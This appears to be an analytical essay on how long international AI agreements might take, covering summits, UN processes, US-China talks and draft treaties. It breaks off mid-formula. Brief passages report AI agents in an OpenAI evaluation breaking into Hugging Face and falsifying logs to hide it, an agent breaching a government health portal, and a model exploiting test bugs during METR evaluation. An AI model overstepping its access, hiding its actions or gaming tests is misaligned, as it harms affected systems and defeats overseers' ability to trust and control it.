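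At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish their policies before the next summit. Twenty-seven governments and the EU signed a statement saying they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement.

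About sixty countries signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The statement contained none of the thresholds that governments had discussed in Seoul. About a dozen companies published safety policies by the Paris deadline or soon afterwards, and the rest faced no penalty for missing it.

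Nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration was mostly about spreading access to AI and its economic benefits, and its measures were voluntary, so governments had few reasons to refuse.

| Summit | Opened | Months since the last one | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1 Nov 2023 | – | signed | signed |
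| Seoul (ministers' statement) | 21 May 2024 | 6.7 | signed | did not sign |
| Paris | 10 Feb 2025 | 8.7 | did not sign | signed |
| New Delhi | 16 Feb 2026 | 12.2 | endorsed | endorsed |

If AI systems' time horizon doubled every six months, it would roughly double between the first two summits and quadruple between the last two. The gaps probably grew because later hosts invited more countries and covered more subjects, and such meetings take longer to prepare, rather than because AI seemed less urgent.

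Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The series has no permanent secretariat that could bring governments together sooner if AI advanced faster than expected, so its timing follows the calendar rather than the pace of AI.

### Twenty-two months to a first UN meeting

After agreeing that it needed new AI bodies, the United Nations took almost two years to convene one. An advisory group that the Secretary-General set up in 2023 had recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments endorsed both in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the later steps.

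| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | – |
| General Assembly resolution creating the panel and the Dialogue | August 2025 | 11 |
| Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members | February 2026 | 6 |
| First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | July 2026 | 5 |
| Second Dialogue (planned) | May 2027 | 10 |

The longest delay came before the resolution, while governments that had already agreed to create the two bodies worked out their design. The appointments were faster, partly because the Assembly could vote on them. It approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach.

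The panel's first report was due at the Geneva session, about five months after the appointments and eleven months after the resolution. That is a tight schedule for an international scientific body. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took about 21 months from its first session to its first report, although that report was a much larger piece of work.

The Geneva session could not have produced a treaty text, because the Assembly had limited the Dialogue's role in advance. Camelli and de Mooij explain that it is a "non-negotiating format" in which governments, companies and researchers meet for two days a year, alongside another conference, to exchange practices and discuss the panel's findings. The Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget and depends on voluntary contributions.

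Six months before the session, Camelli and de Mooij wrote that they hoped the first two Dialogues could build a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a framework with six annexes for governments to negotiate. One annex would set out a common way to test frontier models, with shared categories of risk. They argue that governments made progress on climate change, migration and health only after combining scattered efforts into one agreement with annexes.

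The health example is awkward because the pandemic agreement cannot open for signature until governments agree on its annex. The timetable also looks optimistic, because the first two Dialogues are only ten months apart and neither has authority to negotiate.

The UN's main advantage is that every country belongs to it. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 118 countries that take part in no existing international AI governance initiative. But they report that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work. A UN process adds many governments but very few frontier developers, so US-China talks matter more for limits on the most capable systems.

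### The US-China talks begin twice

President Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months later. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides did not announce a joint result or a second round.

On 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement was not legally binding and had no means of verification, but it was the first time the two leaders had jointly accepted a limit on the use of AI.

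The next formal step came almost two years later, during trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade talks. The ministry may have meant the first as part of the trade talks, since the Geneva meeting was 28 months earlier. Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN.

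Xi was in Washington for a state visit that same week, and the White House published the results late on Friday 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises them: the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two results.

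The two accounts differ mainly in wording. The White House used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for all AI, and said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text used "artificial intelligence". For the next session of the dialogue, the Americans wrote "by November" and the Chinese wrote "in November".

Bessent described the plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

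Testing before release would be a more useful subject for US and Chinese officials than general views on risk, because they could compare actual procedures. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri similarly proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

The caption to that article, which appeared on 24 November, still lists the next session as due that month. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, had reported that the session was expected around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. UDN gives a later date, 27 November, and says officials were preparing the agenda and the list of participants online and in person. UDN's report was written before that date, so it shows that the session was planned but not whether it took place.

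### An oral understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

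The missing text matters because Bessent described the understanding in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles without human involvement would break the first version but comply with the second.

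The word "involved" is also vague, because an officer who approves an AI system's recommendation within seconds would still count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent does. He fears that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

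Beijing's public wording was more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This fits Bessent's account, but it would also fit a much weaker understanding between the two countries.

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the nuclear statement of 2024, which concerned a single decision. It is also less secure, because in 2024 both governments put the same commitment in writing. A later American or Chinese government could deny that the understanding existed or interpret it as it liked. The understanding does show how quickly leaders can accept a principle that requires little of them. They agreed on it in the same week that the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons ended with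 the United States still opposed to binding rules.

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had also agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, calls this a significant change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. But neither government had announced what the guardrails would be, when they would negotiate them or how they would apply them.

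### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

On 10 November, more than six weeks after the September summit, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that the leaders would try to bring the idea "closer to fruition". This was not slow compared with the 1963 hotline, which took 21 weeks from Soviet acceptance to its first day of operation. At that pace, the AI channel would open in mid-February 2027.

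Setting up the channel is probably easier than deciding what it covers and who will use it. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. The investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that it could mean a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and that it also matters who is at each end of the channel. The leaders were the obvious users of the 1963 US-Soviet hotline, but the first to notice an AI incident might be a company's security team, which has no contact with a foreign government.

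Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a US-China channel for reporting serious AI incidents would first require each country to have a domestic system that makes major AI companies report them. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks its survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

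The first of these steps could take longest, because a duty to report usually requires a law or regulation, and each government would set one up for its own reasons and on its own timetable. Until then, the channel could carry only what companies choose to disclose or intelligence agencies happen to find.

Even a company that wants to report an incident may not know about it in time. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents running in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, says that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

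If the target had been a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing could have known of an attack for days before anyone in Washington could explain it. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted by The Straits Times, that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". A channel would at least let American officials say they were investigating, though Chinese officials might not believe them.

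Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. Governments have a much stronger reason to report the accidents. A state that has ordered an attack will not announce it on a hotline, but it could use the hotline to pass the attack off as an accident. The hotline would therefore work better if each side could support its explanation with evidence, such as records of what the AI agents had been told to do.

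### Did the July attack lead to the channel?

The channel is the best candidate so far for a process in AI diplomacy that was triggered by an event. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July, and OpenAI and outside researchers published detailed reports in August. On 19 and 20 September the United States pressed China for an alert system covering AI incidents that threaten national security. The two governments announced the channel on 25 September, ten weeks after the first disclosure.

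The agreement also fits the event, because the two governments could have chosen many other AI topics but agreed on a way to warn each other about incidents. Triolo told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which is close to what had just happened. Australia has also said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

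This evidence, though, comes from outside experts and is about what the channel is for. Bessent, as Sputnik quotes him, spoke of serious incidents in general. The order of events shows that the governments did not agree on the channel before the attack, but it cannot show that they would have done nothing without the attack.

There are other plausible causes. Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May, and governments need results to announce at a state visit. An incident channel suited the occasion because it restricts neither country. The idea was also familiar from the Cold War, and the Biden administration had opened talks on AI risks before any of these intrusions. The Straits Times lists better communication about AI risks among the combined results of the May and September meetings. If the leaders agreed on any of that in May, the July attack cannot have started it.

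An account from the negotiators would be the best evidence of whether the attack led to the incident channel. If they had no plans for a channel in early July and had a draft by August, the attack probably caused them to create it. If a draft already existed in the spring, the attack at most made the channel more urgent. Without such an account, the most defensible reading is that the intrusions made the channel easier to agree on and may have influenced its subject, while the summit calendar determined its date.

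Diplomacy prompted by AI incidents may speed up less than AI does if it has to wait for leaders to meet. Suppose the intrusions did prompt the channel, but leaders had to meet to approve it. If the attack had come six months earlier, in January 2026, the next such meeting would have been in Beijing in May. The channel would then have come about four months earlier instead of six, because officials would have had to wait for the summit. Frequent leaders' meetings shorten such waits. Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

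### What each government rules out

The United States accepts talks about AI but rejects binding international rules. Three days after the September agreement, Stan quoted Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The administration has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

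These statements are aimed at multilateral rules. They leave some room for a bilateral deal, and Trump stressed that the guardrails would be for "the two of us". A bilateral deal would also cover most frontier development. But Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead over China, so Washington might accept an agreement that slowed both countries equally only if it preserved that lead.

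On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in an essay for companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Asked about the essay two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for all parties to promote the "open and inclusive development of AI".

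Guo was clearly dismissing Amodei's proposal, although he does not mention slowing down in the quoted remarks. Besides a slowdown, Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, according to *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It is less clear whether Beijing would also refuse a slowdown without the chip controls.

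Trump was no keener on slowing down, saying the day after Amodei's essay appeared that "whoever wins AI, wins". Both governments therefore reject a slowdown, the measure that would give diplomats the most extra time. They disagree about global governance, which Xi supports in principle and has promoted among developing countries.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, explaining the Chinese objection to the Associated Press, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants China's help while restricting its access to the chips that frontier AI needs. Within weeks, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to limit the advanced chips that Chinese customers can rent in data centres abroad. It did so on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

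The two governments' agreements so far stay within these limits, because a dialogue and a warning channel don't restrict either side's AI development. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Both spoke before Trump announced the joint guardrails, but his announcement gave no terms or dates, so it is weak evidence against their views.

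The talks also depend on trade relations, because officials run the AI dialogue within the trade negotiations. This gives it senior leaders and regular meetings, which the 2024 talks lacked, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could now also interrupt the discussion of AI risks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of how long the better relations can last. The trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, before the channel would open even if it were set up as quickly as the 1963 hotline.

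## Expert estimates and draft agreements: how long an AI treaty might take

Trump gave no dates for the joint guardrails he announced in November 2026. A few researchers outside government have estimated how long a serious US-China agreement on AI would take. Others have drafted such agreements, and one draft sets deadlines to the day.

### Four years from alarm to signature

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated that the United States and China would need about four years to reach an agreement on safe AI development. His 90 percent range was two to eight years. The agreement, which he called CHARTS, would ban large training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems with goals their developers did not intend. Members would check on one another through chip activity logs and data centre inspections, and would keep AI chips away from countries that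 had not joined.

Guest measures his timeline from a "risk awareness moment", the point after which the people whose views matter are concerned enough about extreme AI risks that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. He thought CHARTS would require such a moment among policy elites, and probably the public, in at least one of the two countries. One alarmed country might be enough, because it could offer concessions on unrelated issues in return for the other joining.

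To get a starting figure, he averaged the time that five groups of earlier agreements had taken:

| Group of agreements | Weight | Average years | What Guest measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 | Start of talks to signature |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Start of talks to signature |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the agreement taking effect |
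| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature |
| Those that concerned security and that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest lowered it to four, mainly because he expected leaders who feared a catastrophe to hurry. He stopped at four partly because even frightened governments might stall while they learned which safety measures worked best.

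The safeguards agreements contribute 1.9 of the 4.5 years, although they have only a fifth of the weight. The other four groups average 3.3 years. The safeguards figure measures how long countries took to accept inspections under an existing treaty. It may be a fair guide to how reluctant governments would be to admit AI inspectors, but it is little help in estimating how long they would argue over a new text.

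Guest's estimate is probably also too low for another reason. He counts from the alarm, but allows only some months between the alarm and the proposal of a treaty. That gap was 25 days after Chernobyl but 22 months for Covid-19. A ban on training runs would require far more of governments than the agreements that followed either event.

The four-year estimate also applies only if the United States and China seriously try to negotiate. Guest thought there was about a 40 percent chance of that, even with alarm in both countries and advocates pushing hard for an agreement. He multiplied a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would informally agree on what they wanted from China by a 70 percent chance that serious talks with China would follow (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42).

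Guest saw a 70 percent chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be in force or countries would informally be following most of it. Of the nine arms control agreements from the Limited Test Ban Treaty to New START, only three entered into force that quickly. Informal compliance is easier to achieve, but Guest had not looked at how long verification usually takes to set up, and he thought further research might move his estimate to anywhere between 40 and 80 percent.

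### A forecast that came due in 2026

Guest left open whether an agreement would come in time to be useful. A follow-up forum post from the Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to answer that question. Its author guessed that alarmed governments would need only one to two years, perhaps by agreeing in principle first and working out the details later, but used Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had done more research.

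For the period after signature, the author accepted Guest's estimate of six months and added six to twelve months before inspections worked in practice. If chip companies had already started monitoring voluntarily, that last step might take one to three months. The author recognised that founding an inspectorate does not make it operational, which weakens some of the precedents. The test ban organisation, for example, dates from 1996, the year the treaty opened for signature, but it still cannot carry out on-site inspections.

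The author estimated at least a 40 percent chance that there would be enough time to put CHARTS into practice before it stopped being useful. That would happen if, for example, AI no longer needed large numbers of chips, or economies came to depend on AI so heavily that limiting it would do too much damage. The author thought such dependence could arise about two years before "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth above 20 percent a year. The estimate therefore depends on transformative AI being some way off. The author doubted it would come soon, and relied on a review of forecasts with a median date of 2045.

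The analysis also includes a forecast that can now be checked against events. The author put the chance that policy elites were already having a risk awareness moment at 44 percent for the United States and 57 percent for China (54 percent in the summary). If the moment had not yet come, the author estimated a 60 percent chance of one by 2026, with a range of 48 to 72. Combining the American figures gives a 78 percent chance by 2026 (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.6), although the author did not combine them.

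The author named four developments that could bring the moment about, and at least two have happened. The first was a major leap in capabilities, such as a GPT-5 or GPT-6, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The second was a serious incident in which AI systems acted on their own and did harm, which describes the July attack on Hugging Face fairly well. The third was influential people calling for urgent measures such as moratoriums. Amodei's essay comes close, though he asked for a slower pace rather than a halt. The fourth, senior American legislators having a vivid sense of how AI could cause extinction, is hard to observe from outside.

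But there is much less evidence of the political change these developments were supposed to cause. Both governments dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the measures they have since agreed on don't restrict either side's AI development. The forecast therefore looks wrong, though one could argue that extreme measures became "possible" in 2026 and nobody chose them. Guest's definition provides no way to settle this.

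Forecasters often score a prediction by the square of its error, so lower scores are better. A 60 percent forecast scores 0.36 if the event does not happen and 0.16 if it does, while a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way. One result can't show whether the author forecasts well or badly, but it suggests that dramatic incidents and capable models are not enough to start Guest's timeline.

If the moment came in September 2026, Guest's central estimate would put the signature in September 2030, with a range from 2028 to 2034. Adding six months to the central estimate for entry into force, and the Bristol author's six to twelve months for inspections, would give a working agreement between September 2031 and March 2032.

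### What the drafts would do first

People who write proposals for AI treaties know that the usual sequence is slow, and most try to reorder it. The best-known way is a framework convention, the two-step approach used in the ozone and climate treaties. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas think this may be the most workable form for an AI treaty, but warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid with a wide scope and, on issues where states already agree, specific duties from the start.

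Judging by the diplomacy of 2026, those first duties might include reporting AI incidents. Limits on training would have to wait for a protocol, which would require a second negotiation and probably a second round of ratifications. Both steps took under four years for the ozone treaties, but almost thirteen years passed between the 1992 framework convention on climate and the first binding targets taking effect.

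*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts its limits on AI training in the first treaty. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the draft to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, somewhat less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

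Countries would also have to bring their AI chips under monitoring, starting with the largest groups. The draft measures these in equivalents of NVIDIA's H100 chip:

| Deadline after entry into force | Groups of chips under monitoring | Time the smallest such group needs for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | More than 100 | 117 days |
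| Year 2 | More than 16 | 2 years |

Each deadline is about as long as the smallest group in its row would need to complete a forbidden run. Larger groups in the same row could finish before the deadline. For example, a data centre with 9,000 chips could complete such a run in less than a day and a half, but it might not be monitored until day 10.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to prepare in advance. Before the treaty takes effect, officials would be tracking groups of more than 1,000 chips, training inspectors and fitting out secure buildings. The timetable therefore leaves out a good deal of work done before Day 1. The draft is also inconsistent about the smallest groups. Its main text gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate every group above 16 chips, but an appendix allows two years.

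The draft would save time mainly by starting with few decision-makers. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its governing council, each with a veto, and other countries could join the agreement over time. Scher and colleagues think that a deal between the two alone would last perhaps a couple of years before another country's developers caught up. The two could therefore recruit other countries while the first inspections were under way, but they would have only a short time to do so.

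This part of the plan was new. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented an earlier version in August 2025, in which an international agency modelled on the IAEA would run the treaty and the threshold for monitoring chips was eight H100s instead of 16. A small group of like-minded colleagues changed both within about three months, and rival governments would presumably argue over them for much longer.

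The draft would also let the head of its technical body tighten a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. An adjustment under the ozone treaties takes at least a year. Inspectors would start with physical access to the chips, so the agreement would not have to wait for secure hardware that engineers have not yet developed.

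Scher and colleagues describe six stages but don't date any of them, and they accept that the political will to begin does not exist. The first stage includes a joint US-China declaration and some sharing of information. The second includes secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and the full treaty comes only at the fourth. In late 2026 the two countries were somewhere in the first two stages.

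Most drafts concentrate on starting an agreement, but governments will also want to know how it would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes imposing limits on computing power immediately and setting the conditions for relaxing them later. This reverses the order of the Vienna ozone convention, where the limits came later. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limits for two more years or let them end.

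A country could also leave Finke's agreement in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The MIRI draft has no end date and requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. By Fearon's argument, Finke's version should be quicker to negotiate, because governments have less reason to hold out over terms they can leave sooner.

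Finke acknowledges that developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the five years preparing to race ahead afterwards. Agreeing on the conditions would also be difficult. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, from the naval limits of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, defines when its purpose has been achieved.

### A treaty convention that lasts one month

Forethought, a research organisation, has published a much faster plan in a note that it describes as work in progress. Experts would use benchmarks and economic data to watch for signs that AI was about to speed up technological change dramatically. When they judged that AI had crossed an agreed threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month, as it had promised in advance. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds.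 Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

This event-triggered process would settle the mandate years in advance and shorten the negotiation to about thirty days. Governments would still need to ratify the texts afterward, unless they agreed to apply them provisionally.

A month is plausible for drafting, since experts wrote the two Chernobyl conventions in 26 days. But they had earlier texts to work from, and Forethought's convention would have to divide up power and resources on a scale no treaty has attempted. The plan also assumes that the United States would be more than a month ahead of its rivals and that the acceleration would take months or years. If it took weeks, the delegates could arrive too late.

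### Negotiating before the text is clear

David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, thinks governments should not wait for a threshold or a finished draft. In his view, negotiators need a shared goal and some prospect of verification, and they can work out the rest as they go. He points to nuclear weapons, where a widely shared wish to avoid nuclear war led to a series of treaties over several decades, each dealing with part of the problem. His counterexample is the pandemic agreement, which governments began negotiating without agreeing on its purpose. He considers the result a collection of vague commitments.

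Manheim believes the goal of an AI treaty is clear enough, which is that nobody should build superintelligence until it is known to be safe. He would leave negotiators to decide which chips to track and where to set the limits. Some of these details can even wait until after signature, because many treaties let their members update the rules. He argues that because diplomacy is slow, governments that wait for the details before starting talks will lose the time they need to explore them.

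But the United States and China have not accepted this goal. By Manheim's reasoning, AI talks that opened now might turn out as the pandemic talks did. Even a shared goal may not be enough, as the dispute over the Baruch Plan showed in 1946.

Forethought's note contains the best case for waiting. Closer to the threshold, governments would know more about what they were regulating, more leaders would be worried, and negotiators could use better AI systems. An early treaty might restrict the wrong things, as SALT I did. Manheim would reply that governments may by then have too little time to act on what they had learned.

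The two positions overlap. Forethought also expects most of the drafting to happen before its convention meets, as often happens with new constitutions. Guest, too, advised researchers in 2023 to develop proposals and test ways of monitoring computing power, but to wait for an unusual opportunity before campaigning for an agreement. History supports early preparation more clearly than early bargaining. Seismologists' trials shortened the test ban talks, whereas thirteen years of meetings on autonomous weapons have yet to produce a treaty text.

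In September 2025, scientists, politicians and other public figures called for an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Red lines are things that no country would allow AI systems to do or people to do with them. By late November 2026, the closest governments had come was the oral understanding in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions and the Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, which runs until 2028. Neither is an agreed prohibition, and the deadline was almost certain to be missed.

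Fifteen months would have been a very short time to negotiate a binding treaty. Of the nine arms control agreements, only the Ottawa landmine treaty and New START were negotiated that quickly. But the AI summits showed that governments can issue a non-binding list in a few months when they want to. A lack of time therefore does not fully explain why they had no such list.

### How little anyone has tested these estimates

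Guest looked hard for data on how many proposed agreements governments eventually conclude, and was more than 90 percent sure that nobody had published a good dataset. His 60 and 70 percent figures therefore come from his own judgement. Nobody can check his four-year estimate yet, because the event it counts from may not have happened.

The estimates and drafts are not independent. The Bristol author used Guest's figure despite having a much shorter one in mind. Finke assumes a limit like the one Scher and colleagues propose, and both Guest and Scher commented on Finke's paper. Any agreement among these researchers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

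Forecasts with a date and a clear test would be more useful, such as whether, by the end of 2030, the United States and China will both have signed a written limit on the computing power used to train AI. Guest's figures imply that they probably won't have. Even if the risk awareness moment came in 2026, the chance of serious talks would be about 40 percent, and only around half of those talks would have produced a signature by the 2030 deadline.

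## What an earlier arrival of advanced AI would cut

If Guest is right, the United States and China would need about four years to get from alarm to a signed agreement. The most widely used measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that the best systems can handle. Over those four years, that length could grow by a factor of about a hundred or about four thousand, depending on which recent growth rate continued.

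### How far AI could advance during the talks

That measure is the time horizon, here at a 50 percent success rate. Most of the data come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve relating those times to an AI system's chance of success.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January with more tasks, the doubling time was still between six and seven months for the whole period, but only 131 days (just over four months) for systems released since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives a figure of four months.

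If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 4,096-fold in four years (12 doublings), and a 16-hour horizon becomes 33 years of full-time human work. Doubling every seven months gives 116-fold growth (about seven doublings), and the same 16 hours becomes a little under one year. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody knows whether either rate will last, but negotiators would have to plan differently for each.

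It is also getting harder to tell how fast AI is advancing. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because METR had too few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR, where she works, estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the ends of that range are about 15 months of progress apart. So a government could not have used this measure to tell whether AI was six months ahead of schedule.

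Cheating by the systems makes the figures even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run on the same software. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that AI systems remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

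A stronger objection is that even accurate horizons would be a poor guide to real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, largely from OpenAI data, that horizons greatly exaggerate the length of research task that AI can complete inside a company, and that the gap is growing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

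Naam is right that the level is low, because a 50 percent horizon of a few hours is far below METR's 16 hours. But growth looks faster than he suggests. OpenAI's agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than at two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Naam's claim of slow growth concerns tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time, so both findings could be true. OpenAI's researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

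### Arrival in two years or in twenty-four

Forecasters disagree even more about when advanced AI will arrive than about how fast it is improving. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. Naam notes that the project's leaders, in recent updates, still expect such a takeoff fairly soon.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median forecaster expected it in 2047.

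Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute's panel forecast when AI would outperform the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas the AI Futures scenario depends on AI that can do AI research. AI that can do AI research could arrive years earlier, and it matters more for an agreement meant to stop dangerous research from accelerating.

The examples below assume that advanced AI arrives either 24 months after December 2026, close to the short forecasts, or 288 months after it, in the panel's year of 2050.

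### The chance that an agreement comes first

Suppose that work on an agreement starts now and that the hazard rate is constant, so the chance of concluding in the next month is always the same if the work is still unfinished. If half of all such efforts would succeed within 48 months, the chance of having an agreement by month t is

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/48)

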